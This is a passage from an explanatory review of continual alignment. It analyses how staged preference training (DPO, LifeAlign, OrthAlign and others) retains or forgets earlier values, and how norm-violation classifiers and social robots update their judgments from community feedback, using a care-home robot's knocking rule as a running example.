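They then checked these recommendations on a second dataset, where 14 of the 20 were right. These included all 12 recommendations to use a prompt and the one for tradition in Qwen2.5-7B, but only one of the seven intermediate recommendations. A prompt was enough in 17 cases on the second dataset, so recommending a prompt every time would have been right more often than the researchers' method. The study is reasonable evidence that some values are harder to change than others, but not that anyone can reliably predict which ones need training.

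It also measured answers to survey questions about broad values rather than verdicts on single actions. A model might consistently favour tradition in its survey answers and still change its verdict on knocking because of one sentence in the prompt.

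## Does training on new values erase earlier ones?

Developers usually give a language model its broad values by training it on thousands of pairs of answers, each marked to show which is better, rather than through single edits. They add further goals as new data arrive. Suppose the supplier of the care-home robot first trains its language model to avoid harmful answers and some months later trains it to be more helpful. If the second round contains no examples from the first, it could weaken the robot's caution without anyone intending it.

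Most research on this problem concerns broad preferences, such as for helpful, harmless or coherent answers, rather than particular moral norms. "Be helpful" does not specify whether a particular action is required, allowed or forbidden in a given context. A model could keep its overall harmlessness score while losing a particular norm, such as knocking before entering a room.

### Preference training in stages

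Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model in training with a frozen copy called the reference model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, let

h = log[π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)] − log[π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)],

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer. h is positive when the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the reference does. The loss for the pair is

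−log σ(βh), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The constant β limits how far the model moves, so a larger β keeps it closer to the reference. (In the formula from Dierking and colleagues, a larger β had the opposite effect.)

Training starts from the reference model, so at first h = 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β = 0.3 and training makes the odds of the preferred answer ten times higher. Then h = 2.30, σ(βh) = 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. The factor 1 − σ(βh), which scales the next update towards the preferred answer, has fallen from 0.50 to 0.33. This factor keeps shrinking as the model learns the pair but never reaches zero.

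When developers train in stages, they start the second stage from the model the first stage produced and usually make it the new reference model. The loss then covers only the second stage's preference pairs, so the earlier values persist only through the starting weights and the new reference model.

### Four pairs of objectives, in both orders

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives in succession, trying both orders on each of four datasets. For every test pair, they checked whether the trained model favoured the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did. The original model scores 50% by definition. A harmlessness score of 61% means that the trained model favoured the harmless answer more strongly than the original did on 61% of test pairs, not that it chose the harmless answer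 61% of the time.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | First objective after stage 1 | First objective after stage 2 | Second objective after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 83.9% |
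| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instruction-following | 82.4% | 84.1% | 87.9% |

On HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the model's score on the first objective fell after it was trained on the second, but not back to 50%. Harmlessness dropped by 5.6 points when trained first, and helpfulness by 10.7. Even before the second stage, training on harmlessness had lowered the helpfulness score to 38.1%, well below where it had started.

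Harmlessness held up much better on PKU-SafeRLHF. Many of the dataset's pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer, which makes harmlessness easy to learn. The preferred answers in its helpfulness data are mostly benign, so later training on them rarely worked against harmlessness. Helpfulness held up less well, falling by 9.9 points when harmlessness training followed.

On UltraFeedback, training a model to follow instructions also improved its honesty, and training it on honesty improved its instruction following. A model trained only to follow instructions already scored 84.3% on honesty, so the two sets of preference pairs seem to reward much the same answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a model would keep a value that later training does not reward.

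An average can also rise while many individual results get worse. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin (βh, measured against the original model) roughly doubled, from 0.62 to 1.23, even as the helpfulness score fell. A minority of pairs must have gained a lot while many others declined. On HH-RLHF, with the same training order, only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved during the second stage, and the quarter that the model had favoured most strongly lost the most. Some of that loss may be regression to the mean, since some of those pairs probably scored high at first by luck.

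### Much forgetting, little order spread

The HH-RLHF models had similar final scores in both training orders. Depending on the order, harmlessness finished at 61.4% or 59.7% and helpfulness at 57.8% or 55.4%. These differences are only 1.7 and 2.4 points, although forgetting was as high as 10.7 points.

Order spread stays small because an objective also does worse when it comes second. Helpfulness reached 66.1% when the model learned it first but only 57.8% when it learned it after harmlessness, a shortfall of 8.3 points. With two lessons, the order spread is simply the difference between forgetting and this shortfall, ignoring the sign:

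order spread = |forgetting − shortfall|.

For helpfulness, that is 10.7 − 8.3 = 2.4. The same calculation for all eight objectives gives:

| Objective | Forgetting when taught first | Shortfall when taught second | Order spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, HH-RLHF | 5.6 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| Helpfulness, HH-RLHF | 10.7 | 8.3 | 2.4 |
| Verbosity, HelpSteer2 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Coherence, HelpSteer2 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
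| Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness, PKU-SafeRLHF | 9.9 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Instruction-following, UltraFeedback | −2.7 | −2.8 | 0.1 |
| Honesty, UltraFeedback | −1.7 | −3.6 | 1.9 |

(A negative number means that training on the other objective helped.)

Scores differ by less than four points between training orders. A small difference can mean that the model lost nothing, or that it lost about the same amount in both orders. Here, the model lost a good part of what it could have learned from one objective alone, whichever order was used, so a developer who tested only for order effects might wrongly conclude that staged training was safe.

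The spreads are too small to interpret closely. With 1,000 test pairs, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the HelpSteer2 tests had only 527 and 422 pairs. Bhandari and colleagues also ran each order with only one random seed. The larger drops in score are probably real, but a two-point difference between the orders could be due to chance.

### Gradients at right angles

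Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the forgetting occurs because the two objectives pull the weights in opposite directions. At several points during the second stage, they computed the gradient for the old objective and compared it with the gradient in use. The average cosines ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, so on average the gradients were nearly at right angles (a cosine of 0) rather than directly opposed (−1).

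The adapter's overall movement looked similar. The second stage moved it by 4.5% to 16.1% of its size, almost exactly at right angles to the first-stage adapter. The UltraFeedback run moved the adapter furthest but caused no forgetting, so distance alone does not explain forgetting either.

Moving at right angles to a gradient is not necessarily safe. If an update changes the weights by d, the loss on the old objective changes by approximately

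g·d + ½dᵀHd,

where g is the old objective's gradient and H is its Hessian. When d is at right angles to g, the first term is zero but the second is not. A person walking across a hillside can start out level and still end up lower, because the ground curves.

The measurements may also understate how much the objectives oppose each other. Each comparison used one fixed batch of old examples, and memory limited its size. A gradient from a limited batch is noisy, and noise pulls the cosine between gradients towards zero even when the underlying gradients conflict. Harmlessness training alone lowered helpfulness on HH-RLHF by 11.9 points, which suggests some conflict. Bhandari and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and propose drift, unequal signal strength or lack of exposure to the old data as alternative explanations.

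### Why order should cancel out in theory

In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues proved that the order of the training stages makes no difference under ideal conditions. They wanted to measure how much each source of preference data contributes to a model. This normally requires a separate model for every combination of sources, or 511 models for nine sources. Their result reduces that number to nine.

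The proof depends on the moving reference. DPO's loss depends only on how the model differs from its current reference, so a given source calls for the same change wherever training starts. Write f₁ and f₂ for the changes that two sources make to the log-odds between two answers. After both stages,

final log-odds = original log-odds + f₁ + f₂,

and the sum is the same in either order.

This is the same calculation that the Bayesian agent described earlier uses, and it has the same weakness, which is that the earlier value counts as much as the later one. If 80% of the comparisons in the spring favour knocking and 80% of those in the autumn favour leaving the door alone, the two changes cancel. The robot ends with the preference it had before either stage, although the home's preference has changed.

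Suppose the developer instead kept the original model as the reference throughout. Under the same ideal conditions, the second stage would end exactly where training on the second source alone would have ended, and nothing from the first source would remain. The choice of reference can therefore decide whether old values count fully or not at all.

Real training departs from two of these conditions in ways that matter for norms. The first is that each source has a finite best solution. DPO has none when every comparison points the same way, as is usual for a clear rule, because it can always reduce its loss by making the preferred answer still more likely. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant with the loss (βh − ½)², avoids this by aiming for a fixed margin. The second condition is that the data from each source determine the relative odds of every possible answer to every prompt.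 No real dataset does this. A model fills the gaps by generalising from its examples, so training on helpfulness can change its answers about safety.

Tamine and colleagues therefore tested how well the result holds in ordinary training. They divided UltraFeedback by prompt source into nine parts, and trained four small models with IPO on three, six and nine of them, each in three orders. On 512 test pairs, they measured how much more likely each model was to produce the preferred answer than the rejected one, and averaged the differences between orders. For comparison, they trained the same order three times with different random seeds. Changing the order made at most twice as much difference as changing the seed. DPO gave similar results on the two models they tried.

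They also compared staged training with ordinary training on all the data at once. For the smallest model, with 135 million weights, the two methods led to different choices of the better answer on only 1.3–3.0% of the test pairs.

These results are encouraging for a developer who receives compatible data in batches. They are weak evidence about what happens when values change, because the nine sources have different prompts but the same standard for a good answer. An effect up to twice as large as the seed's also isn't negligible if the seed has a large effect.

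### A general loss for keeping old values

If plain staged training does not protect old values reliably, a developer can change the training. Chen and colleagues summarise the options in one formula:

L = L_pref + λR − γM.

L_pref is the loss on the current preferences. R measures how far the model has moved from its earlier behaviour, and λ sets the penalty for moving. M is what the method gains from a stored memory of past preferences, weighted by γ. If λ and γ are both zero, the formula reduces to plain staged training. If λ is very large, the model hardly learns the current preferences.

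The formula is only an outline, since M can stand for quite different procedures. They all assume that old behaviour is worth keeping, because R penalises departures from it whether or not anyone still wants it. Suppose a number m represents the robot's view on knocking, with 1 for required and 0 for forbidden. The robot has learned 1, and the home now forbids knocking. With a new loss of m² and a penalty of λ(m − 1)², the total is smallest when m = λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, m is 1/2, so the robot treats knocking as optional even though the home forbids it.

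### Weighting and anchoring

*Continual proximal policy optimisation* (CPPO) protects old values by changing how much each training example counts. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. PPO limits how much an answer's probability can change in one round of updates, but it measures that change from the model as it was just before the round. Many small changes can still add up to a large change from what the model learned months earlier. In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) weight the examples so that some drive new learning and others consolidate what the model already does. They wanted to avoid completely retraining a model whenever new questions or feedback arrive.

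For each prompt, *COPR* (2024) takes a set of possible answers, calculates the probabilities that an ideally trained model would give them, and trains the model to match these target probabilities. It calculates them using the reweighting by reward that Dierking and colleagues describe, with 1/β in place of their β. If two answers start out equally likely, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1, the targets are 73% and 27%. Training therefore has a definite endpoint, unlike DPO on a unanimous pair. To preserve old preferences, COPR constrains the same kind of distribution so that learning new targets does not pull the model too far from earlier ones.

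Protecting a target makes sense as long as the target remains correct. When the home reverses its knocking rule, somebody has to recalculate or drop the old target. Otherwise, the constraint will keep the robot following the old rule.

### A consolidated memory

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, combine three forms of protection: a modified DPO loss, a store of old examples and a filter on changes to the weights. (Chen and colleagues list LifeAlign under reinforcement learning, but its loss is a version of DPO.)

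The loss is

−(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r),

where r is the βh of ordinary DPO. The factor in front reduces the push on pairs that the model already gets right. Differentiating both losses with respect to r shows by how much:

| σ(r) | Example | Push under DPO | Push under LifeAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A pair the model gets badly wrong | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | A new pair | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | A pair the model has learned well | 0.10 | 0.003 |

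For a new pair, at σ(r) = 0.5, the factor is 0.25 and the gradient is about 60% of DPO's. Li and colleagues describe the factor as close to 1 for such pairs, which would leave DPO nearly unchanged. The reduction is far larger for well-learned pairs, so the loss does concentrate training where the model is still wrong.

The second form of protection is replay. After each task, LifeAlign adds a random 20% of the task's examples to a store of fixed size and mixes the stored examples with the data for the next task. When the store is full, LifeAlign removes the oldest examples first.

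The filter works on the change that a new task has made to the adapter:

1. It splits the change into separate directions by singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the change they carry. It keeps the largest ones that together account for 90% of the squared size, and discards the rest as noise.
2. It divides what remains into a part that lies along the directions of earlier updates and a part at right angles to them.
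3. It adds the part at right angles to the model in full, and adds only half of the overlapping part.

In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned six tasks in turn, covering conversation, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. The researchers scored its answers by how much their wording overlapped with reference answers, and also had a language model rate them. The ratings probably reflect values better, because two answers can express the same refusal in different words.

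| Method | Backward transfer, judge | Average final score, judge |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another | −9.21 | 39.72 |
| CPPO | −10.2 | 46.05 |
| Replay of old examples | −6.66 | 49.11 |
| LifeAlign | 1.31 | 57.42 |
| All six tasks together | – | 57.01 |

LifeAlign ultimately matched a model trained on all the data at once, and its performance on earlier tasks improved slightly. The filter contributed most of the gain in the final score. That score was 49.11 with neither the new loss nor the filter, 51.83 with the loss alone, and 55.63 with the filter alone.

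LifeAlign's advantage over plain replay was much smaller on Mistral-7B, where it scored 60.08 against 59.42, which is hardly enough to justify the added complexity. CPPO's poor result also calls for some caution, because Li and colleagues re-implemented it and tested it on far more varied tasks than those it was developed on. In its own evaluation, on a single dataset of Reddit summaries, CPPO outperformed other continual-learning methods.

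When the researchers reversed the order of the six tasks, LifeAlign's backward transfer on the judge's ratings was still positive, at 0.51, compared with −3.41 for replay and −5.64 for CPPO.

None of these tasks withdraws a value taught by an earlier one, and LifeAlign would probably handle such a withdrawal badly. After the home forbids knocking, the store would still contain pairs that favour it. As the robot learned the new rule, it would begin to disagree with those pairs, and the modified loss would then give them the most weight. Replay would keep pushing the robot back towards the old rule until the pairs were old enough to leave the store.

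LifeAlign's filter can also prevent a new lesson from fully reversing an old one. If learning to knock moved a robot's weights by v from their starting point, and forbidding knocking requires them to end at −v, the second lesson must change them by −2v. This change lies entirely along an earlier direction, so LifeAlign would apply only half of it, returning the weights to their starting point and leaving the robot with no rule about knocking. Li and colleagues call the overlapping part a conflict, but the filter halves it whether the new lesson opposes the old one or agrees with it.

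### Separate directions for separate values

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, go further and remove the overlapping part altogether. After training on the first objective, they use singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the change in the weights. They then restrict training on the next objective to a set of directions at right angles to those. In the knocking example, a required change of −2v would become zero, and the robot would keep its old rule unless training found another way to produce the new one.

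To set the number of directions for the new objective, the method simulates strong changes in the candidate directions and measures how much they reduce the model's reward on the earlier examples. It then uses as many directions as it can while keeping that loss within a tolerance. By default, the model must keep at least two-thirds of the original reward, so the separation is looser than the word "non-interfering" in the paper's full title implies. In one experiment, harmlessness fell from 93.8% with 12 directions to 81.3% with 26, while helpfulness barely changed beyond 14.

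Lin and colleagues support the method with a theorem about curvature, which is the right thing to worry about if updates already tend to be at right angles to old gradients. Under its assumptions, an update Δθ that avoids the k most curved directions changes a safety score by at most

½ λₖ₊₁ ‖Δθ‖²,

where λₖ₊₁ is the largest curvature among the remaining directions. But they define the score so that higher is safer, and the theorem then limits how much safety can improve. It offers protection only if one reads the score as a loss. In practice, the method also chooses its directions by the size of earlier weight changes and does not measure curvature, so the theorem does not directly cover what the program does.

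In the experiments with Llama-3 and one choice of datasets, confining DPO's second stage in this way raised harmlessness from 71.2% to 93.8% and helpfulness from about 60% to 65.7%. Harmlessness is the share of harmful requests that the model answers safely, as judged by a classifier. Helpfulness is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a comparison model. The starting model scores 50% on helpfulness.

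Lin and colleagues also reversed the order of training, using UltraFeedback for helpfulness and SafeRLHF for harmlessness:

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73% | 50.00% | 48.37% |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.38% | 35.90% | 63.14% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.46% | 77.23% | 57.85% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.07% | 71.12% | 79.59% |
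| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.69% | 61.87% | 77.27% |

They conclude from the averages, 79.6% and 77.3%, that the method is robust to order. The separate scores do not support this. Helpfulness differs by 9.3 points between the orders and harmlessness by 4.6, in opposite directions, so the average conceals most of both. (Another table in the paper gives 69.93% instead of 71.12% for helpfulness in the first order, which would still leave a spread of about 8 points.)

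The single-objective rows also give a rough idea of forgetting. If OrthAlign's first stage performed like ordinary DPO on the same objective, harmlessness fell by only about 2 points when helpfulness was trained second, but helpfulness fell by about 15 points when harmlessness was trained second. Using separate directions seems to have protected harmlessness well and helpfulness poorly. The two-stage models are still far more balanced than either single-objective model, which may be what matters for many products, but a care home that needs a helpful robot might find the loss of helpfulness too large.

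### Who decides which values to keep?

Chen and colleagues argue that continual alignment is partly a problem of "continual arbitration" between values. Even if a model had better memory, its developer would still have to decide how much weight to give recent preferences relative to older ones, whether safety constraints should override local preferences, and whether the same model should apply different values in different cultures or domains.

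Choosing a training method means deciding how much the past should count, whether or not anyone notices. Setting λ in the general loss is one such decision. Another is LifeAlign's halving of overlapping changes, a value the researchers chose because it gave the best test scores. Test scores are a reasonable basis for setting a technical constant when every old answer remains correct, but a strange one for deciding whether a community's former rule should still bind a robot.

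One proposal in the survey is to store safety constraints in frozen layers and changeable preferences about helpfulness in adapters, so that later helpfulness training would not overwrite the safety layers. However, safety norms change too. After the robot had started work, for example, the home instructed it to enter at once when an alarm sounds, and frozen layers could not have learned this new norm. The adapters could also change how the whole model behaves, even with the safety layers intact.

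LifeAlign uses its record of past updates to filter new ones, then merges everything into one set of weights, so a robot trained this way could not look up one set of values for a care home and another for a hospital. The survey nevertheless suggests that LifeAlign points towards another solution, in which a model retrieves the preferences that suit its current domain.

For particular norms, the need for arbitration may be less severe than the survey implies. When the manager forbids knocking, the home has already decided which rule to keep. The training method only needs to receive that decision and release the old rule while protecting the others. In the general loss, this would mean replacing the single penalty λR with a separate penalty for each norm:

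λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + λ₃R₃ + …

Reversing or repealing a norm would mean setting its penalty to zero, deleting any stored examples of it, and leaving the penalties for alarms and privacy in place.

Broad preference data are not sorted by norm. A harmlessness dataset may contain thousands of pairs of answers with no record of which rule each pair reflects, and a single answer can reflect several rules. Before the robot's supplier could drop the knocking rule, someone would have to find every pair the robot had learned it from.

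## Do classifiers of acceptable behaviour improve when updated from feedback?

Dropping a norm is simpler when each training example is a single case with a single label, as it is for many classifiers of acceptable behaviour. For example, people mark a Wikipedia edit as vandalism or rate a robot's vacuuming as inappropriate, and the classifier learns to predict these labels. If people later change their minds, they can relabel those cases and train the classifier on the new labels.

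### Vandalism on Wikipedia

*Ensemble and Incremental Learning for Norm Violation Detection* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2022) describes a classifier that learns from the latest Wikipedia edits and discards older ones. Crowdworkers labelled the 32,439 edits in its dataset as vandalism or ordinary. Only 2,394, about 7%, are vandalism, so a program that called every edit ordinary would be right 93% of the time but detect no vandalism.

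To deal with this, the system trains many small neural networks on balanced samples and lets them vote. Edits arrive in blocks of 512, and a typical block has about 36 vandalism edits and 476 ordinary ones. The system divides the ordinary edits into 13 groups of about 36 and trains one network on each group, together with all the vandalism. (A second version learns from one edit at a time. It repeats each edit a random number of times, usually more for vandalism.)

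When the community relabels some of the edits in a block, the system gives this feedback extra weight by copying the relabelled edits until they are as numerous as the block's vandalism. It then adds the copies to every network's training set. In a block with 36 vandalism edits, nine relabelled edits would appear four times each, while a single one would appear 36 times, so one person's correction could count as much as all the vandalism in the block.

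No real community took part in the test. The researchers trained the system on half the data, then used a clustering program to sort the 1,197 vandalism edits in the other half into groups of similar edits. They relabelled the largest group, 618 edits, as ordinary, which amounts to repealing part of the norm. The scores are for recall, the share of each kind of edit that the classifier labels correctly:

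| Edits | Blocks of 512 | One edit at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism, no labels changed | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Ordinary, no labels changed | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Remaining vandalism, after the change | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| Ordinary, after the change | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| The relabelled edits alone | 87.1% | 92.8% |

The paper has no frozen classifier for comparison, but a rough estimate is possible. The block version recognised about 91% of vandalism before the change, so a frozen copy would presumably have kept flagging about 91% of the relabelled edits and got only 9% right. Against that, 87% or 93% is a large improvement. (The block version's mean and standard deviation for the relabelled edits match those for ordinary edits almost to the last digit, so one of the entries may be a copying error.)

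Locality was worse. Compared with the experiment without a change, recall on the remaining vandalism was 4 points lower for the block version and 8 points lower for the other version. The other version learned the new view better, but it missed more of the remaining vandalism because it tended to label everything ordinary.

Recall also does not count false alarms. At the rates in the first two rows, the block version would flag about 2,170 vandalism edits and 3,090 ordinary ones. After the change, when vandalism is rarer, about four in five of the edits it flags would be false alarms.

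Discarding old edits avoids the problem that LifeAlign's stored examples would cause if a rule were repealed. But the networks could gradually get worse at detecting a kind of vandalism that does not appear for several blocks, and the experiment does not test for this.

*A multi-scenario approach to continuously learn and understand norm violations* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2023), a longer version of the study, adds two language models that read the text of an edit instead of a list of its features. The system also highlights the words that contributed most to a verdict. These highlights exposed some faulty reasoning, as "307" and the letter "s" were among the strongest signs of swearing. The researchers could not test a change in meaning because they had only 639 examples of hate speech.

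### Moving a classifier to another community

A new community has few labelled cases of its own and might borrow some from other communities. In *Cross-community Adapter Learning*, Freitas dos Santos, Cranefield and colleagues (2023) kept a small language model fixed and trained one adapter for each of six kinds of hate speech. They trained the swearing adapter on software engineers' Slack chats, and the others on abuse that people had typed at chatbots and a dataset of hate speech written for research. They then trained each adapter further on Wikipedia edits.

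This study does include models that were not updated. The scores below are F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

| Kind of hate speech | Other community only | Other community, then Wikipedia | Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Insults and ableism | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Sexual harassment | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Racism | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
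| Attacks on LGBTQIA+ people | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Misogyny | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

Updating helped every time, by between 12 and 54 points. The Slack adapter had transferred almost nothing to Wikipedia, where its recall was 0.507. An adapter that always gave the same answer would get 0.5 if the scores average the violation with everything else. They appear to, because F1 could not otherwise be so far below both precision and recall. Even so, starting from another community's adapter usually worked better than starting from nothing, most of all for misogyny, which had only 56 examples on Wikipedia.

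Using separate adapters also automatically limits how far an update spreads, because retraining the one for swearing cannot alter the one for racism. The researchers did not test whether an updated adapter still works for its original community.

The high scores need careful interpretation because all 639 Wikipedia edits in the test are hate speech. The adapters were sorting violations by kind, not telling violations from acceptable edits. They also learned the view of a "community" that was really one of the authors, who labelled the edits. A real community's labels would be less consistent.

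### Vacuuming around the guests

Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022), in *Mind Your Manners!*, studied what a household robot may politely do in a living room. They generated 1,000 simulated scenes containing Pepper, a humanoid robot, and varied details such as the number of people, their distance from the robot, and whether music was playing. For each scene, about 15 crowdworkers rated actions such as mopping, carrying drinks and starting a conversation from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Eight of the 16 actions took place within a circle around the robot and eight along an arrow. Most of the ratings concern etiquette rather than morality, since an action such as vacuuming between guests is rude but not morally wrong.

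For some actions, it is doubtful that there was any norm to learn. The researchers measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and about 0 if one rater's scores don't help predict another's. Between single raters, it was 0.34 for mopping within the circle but less than 0.05 for carrying drinks, so the raters do not seem to have shared a norm about carrying drinks.

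The continual-learning model is a Bayesian neural network, which stores a best estimate and an uncertainty σ for each weight. When it learns a new action, it changes each estimate at the rate ησ, where η is the general learning rate. Weights with little uncertainty left after earlier learning therefore change very little. At η = 0.06, a weight with σ = 0.5 changes at a rate of 0.03, and one with σ = 0.01 at a rate of 0.0006.

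The researchers compared it with an ordinary network that had no protection. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors in points on the five-point scale:

| Training | Ordinary network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 actions at once | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Two stages of eight actions | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Sixteen stages of one action | 0.97 | 0.63 |

Learning in two stages raised the Bayesian network's error by 0.05 points and the ordinary network's by 0.14. Almost all of the ordinary network's increase came from forgetting the circle actions, which it learned first. Its error on those averages 0.71, against 0.45 when it learned everything at once. On the arrow actions, which it learned second, its error averages 0.49, against 0.48.

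Tjomsland and colleagues point out that with sixteen stages the networks also had far fewer examples of each action. The Bayesian network's average error was 0.64 on the first eight actions in the paper's list and 0.63 on the last eight. If the network learned the actions in that order, the shortage of examples probably raised the error more than forgetting did.

### More robots and more rooms

If a care home has several robots, teaching each one separately would be wasteful. In federated learning, robots learn from their own data and share weights instead of the data. *Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning* (Churamani, Checker and colleagues, 2024) simulated two or ten robots that learned the circle actions and then the arrow actions from pictures of the same living room. The robots share only the layers that extract visual features. Each robot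 keeps its own final layers, which turn those features into ratings, and its own generator, which imitates features from the earlier lesson so that the robot can rehearse them.

The paper reports that this method gave the best results across its evaluations, which is true for ten robots but not for two. With two robots and no extra training images, its ratings correlated best with people's after both lessons, at 0.53, but its error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the best competing method. Because each robot keeps its final layers private, robots in different homes could share what they know about recognising a crowded room while following different rules there. But if a home told only one of its robots that a rule had changed, the others would not get the new judgement directly through the shared layers.

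*Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) moved from one living room to six simulated settings: a home, two large offices, a hallway, a meeting room and a small office. Its system uses one network to process a copy of each image with the people hidden, and another to process a copy with everything except the people hidden. The setting is handled separately because a group of people may welcome conversation in a living room but not in a meeting room. To limit forgetting, the system rehearses from a store of 60 old scenes.

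Its final error was 0.78, against 0.81 without the store and 0.76 for the same network trained on all six settings together. These gaps are about the size of the variation between repeated runs. A model that has learned little can also keep its error fairly low by giving middling scores. A small vision-language model with no training on the task had an error of only 0.84, but its correlation with people's ratings was 0.22, against 0.55.

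Karpinski and colleagues tried five orders of the six settings. The average error stayed between 0.78 and 0.80, and they conclude that order had a modest effect. As with OrthAlign, some of the effect is not visible in the average. Error on the home scenes was 0.84 when the home came last, 0.88 or 0.89 when it came first, and 0.93 when it came second or third. The range across orders was therefore 0.09 for the home and 0.02 overall, though the home scores also varied a good deal between runs.

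### Ten rooms and thirty questions

A robot can also ask people what it is allowed to do. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, drove a physical Pepper robot through ten rooms at Penn State University, two each of five kinds: bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. Pepper looked round, guessed the kind of room and let a person correct it. It was right in four of the five rooms of a new kind and in four of the five of a kind it had seen before. It then asked up to three yes/no questions about whether it was allowed to do things such as talk quietly or walk around.

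For each kind of room and each action, Pepper stores a lower and an upper bound on the degree of belief that the action is permitted. A "yes" gives [1, 1] and a "no" gives [0, 0]. After a person said that talking quietly was not permitted in one library but was permitted in the next, the bounds were [0, 0.5]. Other entries in the results are [0.5, 1], presumably from a "yes" followed by a "no".

If so, the result depends on the order of the answers, and in an unfortunate direction, because the first answer keeps the upper hand. A robot that heard "no" before a rule was dropped and "yes" afterwards would still lean towards "no". (Dempster's rule, which ignores order, cannot combine two certain answers that contradict each other, so Pepper must be using something else.)

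The results also imply, though Ayub and Wagner do not discuss it, that every time Pepper asked about the same action in a second room of the same kind, it got the opposite answer. Pepper could ask at most 30 questions, three in each of ten rooms. It ended with entries for 24 combinations of action and kind of room, six of which record conflicting answers. Each entry required at least one question and each conflict required a second, which uses all 30. The other 18 entries look certain only because Pepper asked about each of them once.

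There were only six cases, and one experimenter gave all the answers, drawing on earlier research. But the cases are evidence against storing one rule for all libraries. Two libraries can have definite but different rules, and a robot that merges them ends up unsure about both.

### Did any norms change?

Most of these systems learned new things without having to unlearn old ones:

| Study | What arrived in stages | Did old answers become wrong? | Orders tried |
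|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas dos Santos and colleagues, vandalism | New edits, some with reversed labels | Yes, in a simulation | One |
| Freitas dos Santos, Cranefield and colleagues | Labels from a second community | Only for the new community | One |
| Tjomsland and colleagues | New actions | No | One |
| Churamani and colleagues | Arrow actions after circle actions | No | One |
| Karpinski and colleagues | New rooms | No | Five |
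| Ayub and Wagner | New rooms and answers about them | No, but answers differed between similar rooms | One |

Only one study compared several training orders, and its norms never changed. The only study in which a norm changed used a single order, which is defensible for a reversal because the new labels did come last. But the robot studies mostly test whether a classifier can retain old answers, not whether it can discard them.

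### What people tolerate

All of these systems treat feedback as correct. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues call it the ground truth about what violates a norm, and Ayub and Wagner assume that whoever answers Pepper is right. But a moderator who leaves an insulting comment in place has only tolerated it. She may think it is harmless, be tired, or want to avoid the argument that removing it would start, and the classifier gets the same label in each case. In the vandalism experiment, a clustering program picked the 618 edits, so nobody had decided that they were harmless, but the classifier learned to accept them.

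A norm depends on what members of a community demand of each other, so an outside standard of right and wrong cannot determine what the norm is. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues give the example of a slur that people from the insulted group begin to use as a greeting once more of them have joined the community. A classifier that kept blocking the word would penalise the people it was meant to protect, and their feedback is probably the best evidence that it should stop.

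Still, feedback can misrepresent even what the community demands. Suppose nurses at the care home get out of the habit of knocking and nobody complains. A robot that learned from complaints would come to treat knocking as optional. But the rule would still be in force, and residents too frail or too polite to object might still care about it. In Malle and colleagues' terms, compliance would have fallen, but the lack of complaints would be poor evidence that demand had fallen too.

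The feedback also depends on who can object. In the system that Freitas dos Santos and colleagues plan, an edit that the classifier flags never reaches the rest of the community. Everyone can report a violation the classifier misses, but a wrongly blocked edit is visible mainly to its author. Over time this could make the classifier stricter even if nobody wanted a stricter rule.

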